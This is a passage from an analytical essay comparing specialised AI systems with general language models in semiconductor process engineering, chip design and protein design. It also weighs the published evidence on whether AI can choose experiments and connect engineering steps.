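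The results provide little evidence about inventing rules. In a separate test on ten windows, Li and colleagues let VPEvolve continue either with global edits alone or with local rules as well. Local rules reduced the average maximum error from 5.24 to 5.19 nm on polysilicon and from 18.6 to 18.0 nm on metal. They helped in five of the ten windows, and the margin of uncertainty for the benefit included zero on both layers. They also raised the average error. VPEvolve's local rules were also narrower than an engineer's, because the harness tied each one to the spot where the error had occurred, while an engineer's rule has to work wherever the pattern recurs.

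Most of the improvement thus seems to have come from choosing good global settings, which is closer to recipe tuning than the project's aim suggests. Bayesian optimisation failed at this partly because it had only ten trials. At Lam, the algorithms used 32 trials just to get started. Wafers made trials expensive there, but a trial in OPC needs only computing time and a software licence, so a company could give an optimiser many more.

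Nobody printed a wafer, and the software that corrected the masks also predicted how they would print. In a fab, the wafer may print differently from the prediction. The layouts came from FreePDK45, an academic design kit for a generic 45 nm process, which is many generations old. Engineers actually work with a recipe of thousands of old rules that interact across a whole chip, but the main test did not cover this because each window started with an empty store of lessons. The remaining 15.7 nm on the metal layer would probably still be too much for a 45 nm process.

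Within those limits, the experiment is good evidence that a modest general model can improve an OPC recipe in a few trials if people give it the right manuals, tools and measurements. The experiment did not need anything like Bensinger's STEM-level AGI. It is still unknown whether such a model could maintain a real recipe for years.

### Explaining a defect

VPEvolve benefited greatly from OPC software that measured the result of every idea. Failure analysis, the work of finding out why a chip or wafer is faulty, rarely allows such easy testing. An engineer may have a microscope image, some electrical measurements, the wafer's history and a few alarms from the machines. Many causes could fit this evidence, and the engineer may not have thought of the true one. Testing an idea can mean cutting the chip open, which destroys it, or changing a process and waiting weeks to see whether the losses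 stop.

*Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes an agent deployed as a proof of concept at the German chipmaker Infineon. The agent could search the company's records of past failures and its internal wiki, and call an image model for finding air pockets in a chip's packaging. The paper compares two designs. In ReAct, the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. In the other, the model writes a full plan first and revises it after each step. ReAct took about 3.5 minutes per question and the planner 14, and ReAct's best setup also gave better answers.

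The test had 15 questions and more than 2,000 runs with different setups. A language model, Mixtral 8x7B, compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5. The best setup averaged 3.6, and most averaged between 2 and 3. Special tools that prompted the agent to list and rate possible causes did not consistently help. In early tests, the results depended more on how clear the question was and whether the company's records contained the answer than on the agent's design.

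Dobrovsky and colleagues call this way of scoring brittle and subjective. The scores also need caution because the best setup ran on Mixtral, so the model was grading its own answers. The low scores are not good evidence about today's agents, because all the models tested date from 2023 and 2024 and were far weaker than current ones.

SemiFA, the four-agent system that writes a defect report in 48 seconds, named the right type of defect, such as a scratch or a ring, in 92.1 per cent of 140 test images. This headline accuracy figure does not measure how often it found the cause. Most of the images were maps of failed chips, and about a third of the full collection was computer-generated. Of the 14 maps that the system classified as free of defects, five had a defect.

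Kaushik tested the explanations on five cases. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored them from 1 to 5 on how specific they were, how clearly they told an engineer what to do, and how well they fitted the evidence supplied. The average was 3.60, compared with 2.74 when the system had only a description of the image. The explanations scored lowest on how clearly they told an engineer what to do, at 2.4. Leaving out similar past cases raised the average to 3.73, but with only five cases this difference means little.

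None of these scores could measure whether an explanation is true, because Kaushik had written the machine logs himself and the defects had no known cause. In one published example, the system attributed a ring of failed chips, well inside the wafer, to a fault in the nozzle that cleans resist off the wafer's rim, and cited an electrical alarm from an etching machine as evidence. The alarm fits an etching fault at least as well, and a rim-cleaning fault is an odd explanation for a ring that far in. Yet the system's report is specific and refers to the evidence, so a judge using these criteria could easily give it a good score.

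A convincing test would use old cases in which engineers found the cause and confirmed it by stopping the losses. The agent would see only what the engineers had seen at the start. It would be scored on how often the true cause was among its first few suggestions, and on how many wafers or days it took to confirm that cause. Companies have such records but seldom publish them. Current evidence shows that agents can assemble a case file and write plausible explanations, but not that they find causes as well as a yield engineer.

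### Intel's agents

Intel has gone further than a test and is using agents on equipment in its fabs. 이 reports that this equipment supplies ultrapure water, cooling, special gases and chemicals. It does not include the machines that process wafers, although a fault in the water supply can contaminate wafers or stop a line.

The figure of 30 per cent faster detection comes from Intel itself. *From Automation to Autonomy*, a white paper by Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran (2026) of Intel's IT department, reports it for ultrapure water systems, comparing early deployments with "traditional automation systems". The paper does not give the number of anomalies or the detection times behind the figure. 이 presents it as the result of eight months' work up to October 2026, but Intel had already published it in January. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, also said in its announcement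 of a September talk on the project that Intel "is projecting" the improvement. So it isn't clear how much of the 30 per cent was measured and how much was forecast.

Bradley and colleagues estimate a saving of $7.5 million a year from one use of the new software, predicting when the resin that purifies the water will be exhausted. The software forecasts this 90 days ahead instead of 30, and false alarms have fallen by 82 per cent.

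Language models do not appear to be responsible for most of this. The detectors combine neural networks with statistical control charts, including the same kind of moving average that corrects drift in a deposition machine. Intel tested them on its water systems in 2024 and 2025, before it began adding agents to coordinate the work. The agents start after a detector raises an alarm. One collects operating documents and the maintenance history, another proposes causes and asks for evidence, a third checks for spare parts and decides what to do, and a fourth drafts a work order, which a person approves or rejects.

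Helping engineers prioritise alerts may be the more valuable contribution. Seeq, whose software coordinates Intel's agents, says in *From Insight to Action* that engineers already receive thousands of alerts a day and that the hard part is deciding which ones matter. Intel reports that automatic work orders have reduced technicians' workload by 15 to 20 per cent. Some of the other savings needed no AI. *Modernizing Facility Operations with Condition-Based Maintenance and Agent Q* (Ogunseye, 2026) reports that Intel saves about $600,000 a year by servicing compressors according to the hours they have run instead of once or twice a year.

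Intel restricts what the agents can do. The white paper's design includes a connection that would let them adjust valves and settings, but Ogunseye's slides from June rule out direct control of equipment and changes to existing work orders. Seeq, which has an interest in promoting the agents, writes that a language model should not replace expert-led investigations of root causes.

### Plans that a fab can't carry out

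In process engineering, language models most often fail by producing plans that look real but wouldn't work. Banad and Sharif warn that a model may propose steps that no machine in the fab can perform, choose settings outside the process window (the range in which engineers have shown that a step works), or put acceptable steps in an unacceptable order. For example, each heating step may be harmless on its own, but together they may exceed the thermal budget, the total heat a wafer can take before the added ions spread too far. A wafer that carries copper must also stay out of machines reserved for making transistors, because traces of copper would ruin later wafers.

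The standard remedy is a checker, a conventional program that compares each proposal with a list of machines, limits and forbidden sequences. Checking costs little compared with a wafer, but its timing affects how much the model has to redo. Suppose each step of a model's plan has a 95 per cent chance of being valid, independently of the others. A 20-step plan then passes about 36 per cent of the time, so the model needs about three attempts on average. A 100-step plan passes 0.6 per cent of the time and needs about 169. If the checker tests each step as the model writes it, and the model replaces only the invalid ones, the same 100-step plan takes about 105 proposed steps in total. Limits such as the thermal budget are harder to check step by step, because a valid step can still leave too little heat for an essential later one.

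Banad and Sharif argue that filtering finished proposals is the weakest remedy, because the model remains just as likely to fail next time. They think it is better to have a physical simulator steer the model while it generates a proposal, and best to restrict the model's output to a format that can't express an invalid proposal. They would still require the usual tests before production. Their case is strongest for systems that generate mask shapes directly, where checking every candidate with a full simulation takes a lot of computation. They cite a simulator-guided method for designing optical devices that needed about a third as many simulations as leading optimisers, and orders of magnitude fewer than methods that learn only from data.

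The argument is weaker for agents, which can read the reason for a rejection and try again. When the agent at Infineon wrote an invalid database query, the software returned the query with the error message and allowed up to two more attempts. VPEvolve rejects forbidden edits before they use up a trial and stores the results of the edits that run. Neither system changes the model's weights, but the model can avoid repeating a mistake in its next proposal.

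A checker can also make a model look more reliable than it is. None of VPEvolve's final recipes broke the rules for making masks, but the harness would have thrown out any that did. This filtering is fine for a fab, which uses only the final recipe, but it means the lack of violations is not evidence that the model understands the rules.

The Infineon agent had a subtler version of the problem. Its plans often included steps that software can't perform, such as manual electrical testing, so the developers instructed it to add only steps it could complete by processing information. This made the plans executable, but a human analyst might have been right to ask for the electrical test. If only a probe on the chip can distinguish between two possible causes, the agent can complete a plan without that step and still not identify the cause.

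## Specialised systems and general models on the same work

In VPEvolve, a general model chose the corrections and a specialised program measured them, so the two never competed. To learn which kind of system first manages a task in applied science, and which stays ahead, we need tasks that both have attempted. Fabs have published very few examples. Chip design and protein design offer more, partly because software can check much of the output in these fields before anything is made.

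### Google's layout system and its critics

A chip contains large blocks called macros, mostly memory, and a far greater number of small cells. Designers decide where the macros go before software fits the cells around them, and a poor arrangement makes the wires long and crowded. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google applied reinforcement learning to this task in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). Their system puts macros on a grid one at a time. After the last one, a conventional program places the cells, and the system receives a reward

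R = −(W + λC + γD)

where W is the estimated wire length, C measures how crowded the wires are, D measures how tightly the parts are packed, and λ and γ are weights that engineers choose. Because the reward comes only at the end, the system has to complete many layouts to learn which early placements help. Google trained it on older designs first, so that it would start a new one with some experience. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that in under six hours it matched or beat layouts on which human experts had spent months.

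Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the unpublished parts of Google's system and compared it with older methods in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Google's method did worse in most of their tests than simulated annealing, which makes random changes, keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. It also generally did worse than a commercial layout program. The researchers found that Google's code began with cell positions from a commercial tool, and that the layouts got worse without them.

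Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that this test left out the training on older designs, used about a twentieth as many processes to collect experience as the original work, and stopped training too soon. The first complaint is the most serious because learning from older designs was the main idea of the method. But Google had written in the notes to its public code that training from scratch worked about as well on one sample circuit, so the omission was understandable.

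Google has also used the system on its own AI chips, for 10 blocks in one model and 25 in a later one. This is good evidence that the system is useful to Google, but weaker evidence that it beats the alternatives, because no outsider has tried the alternatives on those blocks with the same computing budget.

All the methods in this dispute are specialised. One of them, simulated annealing, dates from 1983, when its inventors at IBM used chip layout as an example. Researchers were therefore applying specialised software to chip layout decades before general models existed.

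### A short lead for ChipNeMo

For language tasks in chip design, by contrast, Liu, Ene and colleagues at Nvidia (2023), in *ChipNeMo*, adapted Llama 2, Meta's general language model. They trained it further on about 24 billion tokens (word fragments), mainly from Nvidia's own design documents and code. This used less than 1.5 per cent of the computation Meta had used to train Llama 2. Nvidia tested the result on answering engineers' questions, writing scripts for design software and summarising bug reports. The largest version beat GPT-4, then the leading general model, at the first two tasks and roughly matched it at the third.

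Much of this lead probably came from access to information, since many of the questions were about Nvidia's own tools and GPT-4 had not trained on Nvidia's internal documents. A company can also supply such information by retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the question. Nvidia found that retrieval helped both general and specialised models.

Nvidia's questions are private, so outsiders can't test newer models on them. The closest public comparison is a test of writing Verilog, a language for describing circuits. In *Revisiting VerilogEval* (2024), Pinckney and colleagues, also at Nvidia, gave models written specifications and checked in simulation whether the resulting circuits worked. OpenAI's general model GPT-4o passed 63 per cent of the problems and Meta's Llama 3.1 passed 58 per cent. RTL-Coder, a specialised model about one-sixtieth the size of that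 Llama, passed 34 per cent. RTL-Coder did impressively for its size, but a general model would have been the better choice for an engineer who wanted working code.

General models have since moved from test problems to real chips. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its models optimised circuits used in Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models. The models also improved existing processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard, and OpenAI tested the models on designing a core from a specification.

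ChipNeMo soon lost its advantage over general models, but its method is still in use. Nvidia gave a general model extra training for one field, and OpenAI is now doing the same with much stronger models.

### Specialised agents on general models

Synopsys, a leading supplier of chip-design software, announced a platform called Autopilot in September 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that the platform has seven specialised agents and that Synopsys plans to make it generally available by the end of the year. The agents cover fields such as verification (checking that a design does what it should), analogue circuits and manufacturing. Smaller agents below them carry out single tasks, such as mask synthesis.

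Synopsys's agents look like the separate services Drexler describes, but they can run on general models. According to the press release *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, reprinted by Design & Reuse, customers can use models from Synopsys, its partners or other companies. Synopsys adds the stored skills, memory and engineering tools. Two of the agents could therefore run on the same model and differ only in their harness.

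Synopsys says that early customers completed verification up to 50 times faster and raised productivity by 30 per cent. The 50-fold figure is the best case, and the release doesn't describe the work that the agents replaced. If the two figures come from comparable projects, the gap between them suggests that verification runs were only a modest part of the engineers' work.

Two days later, Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys (Synopsys, 2026). Existing agents connect a general model to design tools it was not specifically trained to use. OpenAI will instead license Synopsys's tools and train a model to run them, interpret their output and improve a design over many attempts (Design & Reuse, *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*). Engineers will set the objectives and review the results. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hopes to shorten the design process by weeks or months (林,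 2026, *AI加速晶片開發*).

Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, told reporters that the model's output must pass the company's conventional tools before "sign-off", the final check before a design goes to manufacturing. The older software will still be needed even if the model becomes expert at design, because a mistake at this stage can delay a chip by months and require a new set of masks.

### From AlphaFold to GPT-6

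A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. To predict that shape, AlphaFold compares the chain with related ones from other species. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they often touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with patterns from known structures and outputs the position of each atom. In a 2020 contest on structures that laboratories had not yet published, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments.

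AlphaFold had ideal conditions for a specialised system. The target was fixed, researchers had deposited some 170,000 known protein structures in a public archive, and the contest, which AlphaFold won by a wide margin, gave every entrant a fair test. Six years later, general models still don't predict protein structures well. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), predicting a whole structure from an amino-acid chain remains a weakness of the GPT-6 family.

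Designing a new protein is the reverse problem. The designer starts with a purpose, such as binding to a certain spot on another protein, and must find a shape and an amino-acid chain that achieve it. As recently as 2025, OpenAI used a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, for protein work. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that OpenAI trained the model on protein sequences together with information about their evolution and function.

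In November 2026 OpenAI tried general models in the same field. Its paper *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models designed protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. For one target, it first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to make. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9 per cent) showed signs of binding, including at least one for each target.

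凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model that generates protein shapes from random noise. In that paper, Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) also used one specialised model to write the chains and another, AlphaFold, to screen them. In both cases, the system being tested supplied the shape and specialised models helped with the rest. A somewhat smaller share of designs worked with GPT-6.2 than with RFdiffusion.

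The true gap may be wider, because the two tests had only three targets in common: PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA. For these, oaoage lists five, three and one successes. Another target, IL-17A, accounts for 18 of the 35 successes. If OpenAI divided the 322 designs equally among the targets, the rate was about 28 per cent for IL-17A but under 5 per cent for the three shared targets together. Specialised methods have also improved since 2023. In 2025, BindCraft, which adjusts a chain until AlphaFold predicts that it will bind, had reported success rates of 10 to 100 per cent, depending on the target.

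Screening also makes it hard to say how much of the 10.9 per cent is due to GPT-6.2. Suppose only 1 per cent of its designs would bind, and the screening models keep half of those and 4 per cent of the others. Of 10,000 designs, 50 good ones and 396 bad ones would reach the laboratory, so about 11 per cent of those tested would bind. A fairer test would be to send designs from several generators through the same screening and count how many from each bind.

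In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 had less help and wrote the chains itself. It redesigned the loops that six small antibodies use to bind their target, and 128 of 182 versions (70 per cent) still bound. 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026) reports that 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of five medical antibodies (66 per cent) also still bound. These rates are not comparable with 10.9 per cent, because the model started from antibodies that already worked.

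In computer tests, general models have outperformed some specialised ones. In one test, which involves building a whole protein around a given fragment, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time. The specialised RFdiffusion succeeded 27.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than that. GPT-6.2 scored about 93 per cent at predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein, against 50 per cent for the specialised DiffDock-L. These results show that general models are catching up quickly, but computer tests are a poor guide to performance in the laboratory. OpenAI wrote of GPT-4b micro that such tests "are often of limited value", and oaoage notes that the models may have memorised some of the answers.

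Developers are still building specialised models, such as *RFD4-Proteina*, a new joint project of the Institute for Protein Design and Nvidia for designing proteins and other biological molecules. Specialised systems could design binders about three years before a general model could, and the best of them still appear to be ahead. But OpenAI did not have to build GPT-6.2 specifically for proteins, and scientists can use ordinary language to tell it what shape they need.

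### Do abilities rise together?

A specialised system usually improves at one task, but when a general model improves, many tasks may become possible at about the same time. Researchers can estimate how closely abilities rise together by comparing many models' scores on different tests.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) took models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and found the weighted combination that captured the most variation between models. This combination, the first principal component, explained about 80 per cent of the variation. The first three components together explained about 97 per cent.

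If n tests all have the same correlation r with one another, and each counts equally, the share explained by the first component is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With eight tests, 80 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77 between tests, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others, with clear exceptions. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found a similar general component. A second component distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

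These correlations may reflect the mix of small, old models and large, new ones in the samples, since more training makes a model better at almost everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, though neither causes the other. The cause matters less for forecasting, because the scores will keep rising together as long as developers keep making models larger and training them on more kinds of work. But the tests mostly have short questions with known answers, and nobody has shown that scores on them correlate as strongly with the ability to find the cause of a yield loss.

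A strong common factor would also not be enough to make tasks fall close together. Suppose that one number A measures a model's general ability, that A rises by g points a year, and that a model can do a task once A reaches the task's difficulty d. Two tasks then fall

(d₂ − d₁) / g

years apart. If ten tasks have difficulties spread over 30 points and A rises by 10 points a year, they all fall within three years. At 30 points a year, they fall within one. If the spread is 300 points, the last task falls ten years after the first even at the faster rate, although the correlation between tasks is perfect throughout.

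The correlation implies that the dates when general models take over each task are linked. If progress in general models speeds up, the remaining tasks are all automated sooner, and if it stalls, they are all delayed. The dates for specialised systems depend much more on when someone pays for each one. A fab that tracks its automated tasks could therefore see a slow, steady increase for years and then many additions close together, even if software takes over each task separately and no model crosses a special threshold. The effect of those additions on total output depends on which tasks are left.

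OpenAI tested its models on 14 kinds of protein task, and its newest internal model was best at most of them, as we would expect if the tasks shared a common factor. But the same family of models, which did so well at attaching small molecules, is still weak at AlphaFold's original task. General progress had raised most of the scores, which started at very different levels.

### Which system for which task

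These comparisons, together with those from the fab, fall into three patterns.

| Work | First useful system | Ahead in late 2026 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting drift | Feedback formulas | Feedback formulas | Specialised alone |
| Predicting a protein's shape | AlphaFold | AlphaFold and similar models | Specialised alone |
| Placing a chip's macros | Simulated annealing | Specialised layout software | Specialised alone |
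| Writing circuit code | Language models | General models | General alone |
| Improving a chip design | Engineers using design tools | Not settled; general models are improving real circuits | General with tools |
| Improving a mask recipe in a few trials | Engineers using correction software | A general model with that software, in simulation | General with tools |
| Designing a binding protein | RFdiffusion and its helpers | Specialised pipelines, with general models catching up | Specialised, moving towards general with tools |

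A specialised system works best alone when the same well-defined problem keeps recurring. A large language model would correct drift more slowly than a formula, at greater expense and perhaps no more accurately. If general models do take over such tasks, they will probably do so by writing the small programs that perform them.

General models do best alone when the work consists of text or code and requires knowledge from many sources. Less engineering work fits this description than it first appears, because even a model that writes circuit code unaided needs a simulator to show that the circuit works. If the model runs the simulator itself and corrects its mistakes, it is using a tool rather than working alone.

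Banad and Sharif give the best argument for keeping specialised systems in the fab, though it supports specialised tools more than specialised design models. They argue that a larger model or more data won't teach a mask generator the laws of optics, because its training rewards it only for resembling past masks. But a general model can run an existing optical simulator.

Such tools still have a market. Knight (2026), in *AI-powered engineering reshapes chip design*, reports that the start-up Vinci raised $250 million for a model that predicts the physical behaviour of hardware before anyone makes it. Conventional simulation of this behaviour can take days or weeks. Vinci's marketing chief says that more than 40 semiconductor companies use the software in production projects. Faster simulation would also help a general model, which could then try more designs in the same time.

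The evidence favours a general model with specialised tools for work in which engineers have to choose what to try as well as calculate the result. Mask recipes and chip design are both work of this kind, and binder design increasingly is. So is the first half of recipe tuning, although nobody has yet repeated the Lam contest with a current general model. All of these cases are consistent with Bensinger's prediction, since none of the specialised systems does everything that scientists in its field do. None of the general models did either, but they became useful while they were still far from being able to.

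## Choosing problems and connecting the steps

If a fab had a good tool for each of the fifteen tasks in the earlier table, software would tune recipes, search for causes and check proposed changes on request, but engineers would still have to decide what to request.

Suppose a yield team has found two faults but has only enough test wafers to investigate one. The first fault lowers yield by 4 points, and the team has a good lead, so it estimates a 60 per cent chance of fixing it this month. The second lowers yield by 10 points, but nobody has a convincing explanation for it, and the chance of a fix is perhaps 15 per cent. The expected gains are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points and 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points, so the team should start with the smaller fault. A spreadsheet can do the multiplication, but estimating the chances is harder because it requires a sense of how such investigations usually go.

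Engineers also have to notice when they are measuring the wrong thing. A microscope that looks straight down at a hole measures the width of its opening. If the problem is residue at the bottom, software can bring the opening to its target width while the chips keep failing. Someone has to notice that the failures don't correlate with the width, and cut a wafer open to look inside the hole.

Somebody also has to weigh side effects, as with the longer etch that thins the layer below it. Suppose the longer etch raises the share of chips that survive one step from 98 to 99 per cent but lowers the share that survive a later step from 99.5 to 98 per cent. The share that survive both steps then falls from 97.5 to 97.0 per cent, so the fab loses money even though the etching team has met its goal. When a change does help, somebody still has to decide when to stop improving it, because the last small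 gain may have been chance and the next week may be better spent on another fault.

### Process integration and the yield ramp

Integration engineers give each step a target that suits the whole chip, and revise the targets when the results don't fit. They do much of this work, called process integration, during the yield ramp, when a new process goes from its first working chips to a profitable yield. The ramp often takes a year or two for the most advanced processes.

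A simple model shows what has to change. If fatal flaws such as dust particles fall at random on the wafer, and one is enough to kill a chip, the yield is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. When D is 0.5, a chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 61 per cent, and a large AI processor of 6 square centimetres has a yield of only 5 per cent. Reducing D to 0.1 raises these to 90 and 55 per cent.

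The department that runs a dirty machine can usually clean it up alone. But the formula leaves out systematic faults, in which a certain shape or combination of steps fails on wafer after wafer. These faults are common early in a production ramp because nobody has run the new steps together before, and often no single department is responsible for them.

If a full run takes 16 weeks, engineers can complete only three a year one after another, so they start new runs before the old ones finish. They also use short loops, in which test wafers go through only a few of the steps. A short loop produces results in days, but only about the steps the engineers chose to include.

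### From step 50 to step 350

The following fault is invented but fairly ordinary. At step 50, a machine coats the wafer with silicon nitride, an insulator. To save time, a process engineer lowers the temperature and makes the film grow faster. The film has the right thickness and insulates well, so the fab approves the change. But the new film contains more hydrogen than the old one. At step 350, after other layers have covered the film, a furnace heats the wafer. The hydrogen escapes and forms tiny blisters, which break the wires above.

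The drift controller at step 50 has nothing to correct because the thickness is right. The defect classifier labels the blisters correctly. The fault detector on the furnace raises no alarm because the furnace is working normally. Each tool has done its task, but none is designed to solve the blistering problem.

In a process of 1,000 steps that takes 16 weeks, steps 50 and 350 are nearly five weeks apart. By the time the first blisters appear, nearly five weeks' worth of wafers carry the bad film, and engineers have probably made dozens of other changes.

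Software can search for statistical links between the blisters and each wafer's history. If it tests all 350 steps and accepts any link that chance would produce 5 per cent of the time, it will turn up about 17 false leads. If the blisters form only when wafers with the new film go through one particular furnace, the software has to test pairs of steps. There are 350 × 349 / 2 = 61,075 pairs, so even a limit of 1 per cent would give about 610 false leads. A stricter limit would remove most of them, but the software would need data from many more ruined wafers to find the true cause.

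An engineer who knows that nitride films grown at low temperatures hold hydrogen can skip nearly all of this. She can heat two spare wafers, one with the old film and one with the new, and look for blisters the same day. But to think of this test, she needs to know about the change at step 50, the heat at step 350 and the chemistry of the film, and perhaps nobody in the fab knows all three.

Each possible fix has a drawback. The fab can return to the old film and lose the time it saved. It can add a heating step straight after step 50 to drive out the hydrogen, which uses up part of the wafer's thermal budget. Or it can lower the temperature at step 350, which may leave the wires with higher resistance. Each drawback affects a different department, so somebody responsible for the whole chip has to choose.

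A current general model could probably do all of this if it could read all of the fab's records. It might even have an advantage, since it could read every department's list of changes each morning, which no engineer has time to do. But fabs don't seem to have published any tests of this.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

One reason for doubt is that the records leave a lot out. The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, explaining that "we can know more than we can tell". Recognising a face is the usual example. Similarly, an experienced engineer may see that a microscope image looks wrong before she can explain why. People also use the term more loosely for things that somebody could easily write down but hasn't, such as the fact that one instrument reads high for a day after each service.

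For decades Intel had a policy called Copy Exactly. Each new fab reproduced an existing one in every detail that might affect the process, because engineers couldn't be sure which details mattered.

Software can learn to recognise faces or defects from labelled examples even when nobody can state the rule. Unrecorded facts are harder for it to learn. A technician could explain in one sentence that an instrument reads high, but if that fact exists only in her memory, training on documents will not supply it. Knowledge about how steps affect one another is probably the worst recorded, because engineers from different departments exchange so much of it in conversation.

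### Can AI choose the next experiment?

The best evidence on whether AI can decide what to try comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models and 24 human experts on research problems from a set of eight, such as selecting data to train a language model. To test judgement rather than programming, the study allowed participants only to describe experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

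The main measure is the compute multiplier:

M = (computing time the expert needs to reach a score) / (computing time the model needs)

The score used is the final score of whichever did worse, the model or the expert. If a model needs 20 hours to match a result that took the expert 40, M is 2. At least two experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best one. The leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the time taken, had doubled only about every 15 months.

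This is impressive, but the models were weakest at some of the things that a fab's tools leave to people. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models without telling them the scoring method, so the models had to invent their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The 0.54 also probably understates the model's ability, because the experts in the comparison had known the scoring method. Both models in this test nearly always built their own measure. The older one, Opus 4.5, mostly built its measure from its own training data, and the measure often predicted the real score poorly.

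The models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much identical runs differed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and it rarely gave up on an idea partway through. In a fab, not repeating experiments could lead to approving a change because one wafer happened to turn out well.

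Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the AI models' final submissions by originality, and none had a component that was new to the literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either, and 72 per cent of them combined known methods. If most of the engineering in a fab also combines known methods, the AI models' lack of inventions matters less than it seems to.

TasteVal gave everybody the problem, so it doesn't test choosing which one to solve. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, came closer by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. However, a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Models look better when experiments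 determine the right answer. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

There are good reasons to doubt that skill at choosing software experiments carries over to wafers. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked problems that could be scored reliably and quickly, typically in under ten minutes. A model working on such problems can soon replace a bad choice with another, whereas measuring how a change affected a fab's yield may take months. A programmer can also rerun an experiment with only one thing changed, but two wafers always differ in unintended ways. And AI researchers publish much of what they know, while chipmakers keep most of their process knowledge secret.

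On the other hand, choosing well is worth more when each trial costs more, so a fab would gain more than an AI laboratory from a multiplier of 2.3. *AI accelerating scientific discovery* describes one early attempt on real equipment, in which Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist system adapted recipes to one laboratory's home-built deposition reactor in minutes. This was still tuning a single step, and didn't involve tracing a fault through 300 steps.

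### A forecast from 2024

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI about how they expected AI research to be automated. All eight said that automation over the next five years would centre on implementation, such as writing and debugging code, rather than forming hypotheses or analysing results. The two most optimistic thought that within five years AI agents would carry out experiments on their own from a researcher's written description.

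Such agents arrived in about two years, sooner than even the optimists expected. TasteVal depends on one, since the experts and models only described their experiments and an agent did the rest.

The interviewees were right that implementation would come first, but the gap was short. Models passed the experts at choosing experiments, at least on small problems with a clear score, with almost three of the five years left. The interviewees' doubts about analysing results have held up better, given how Fable 5.1 handled chance differences. Eight people are a small sample, and they were talking about their own field. Still, the expectation that process integration will stay human for decades because it takes judgement deserves caution, since AI researchers recently said much the same of their own work.

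Owen also reports that high-level planning takes relatively little of researchers' time but is crucial to a project's productivity. The same is probably true in a fab, where deciding to heat those two wafers might take an engineer a minute and save weeks.

### Why mathematics divides so well

AI agents have completed projects that no single person could keep in mind. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which rewrote it in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which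 its agents had written in 11 days.

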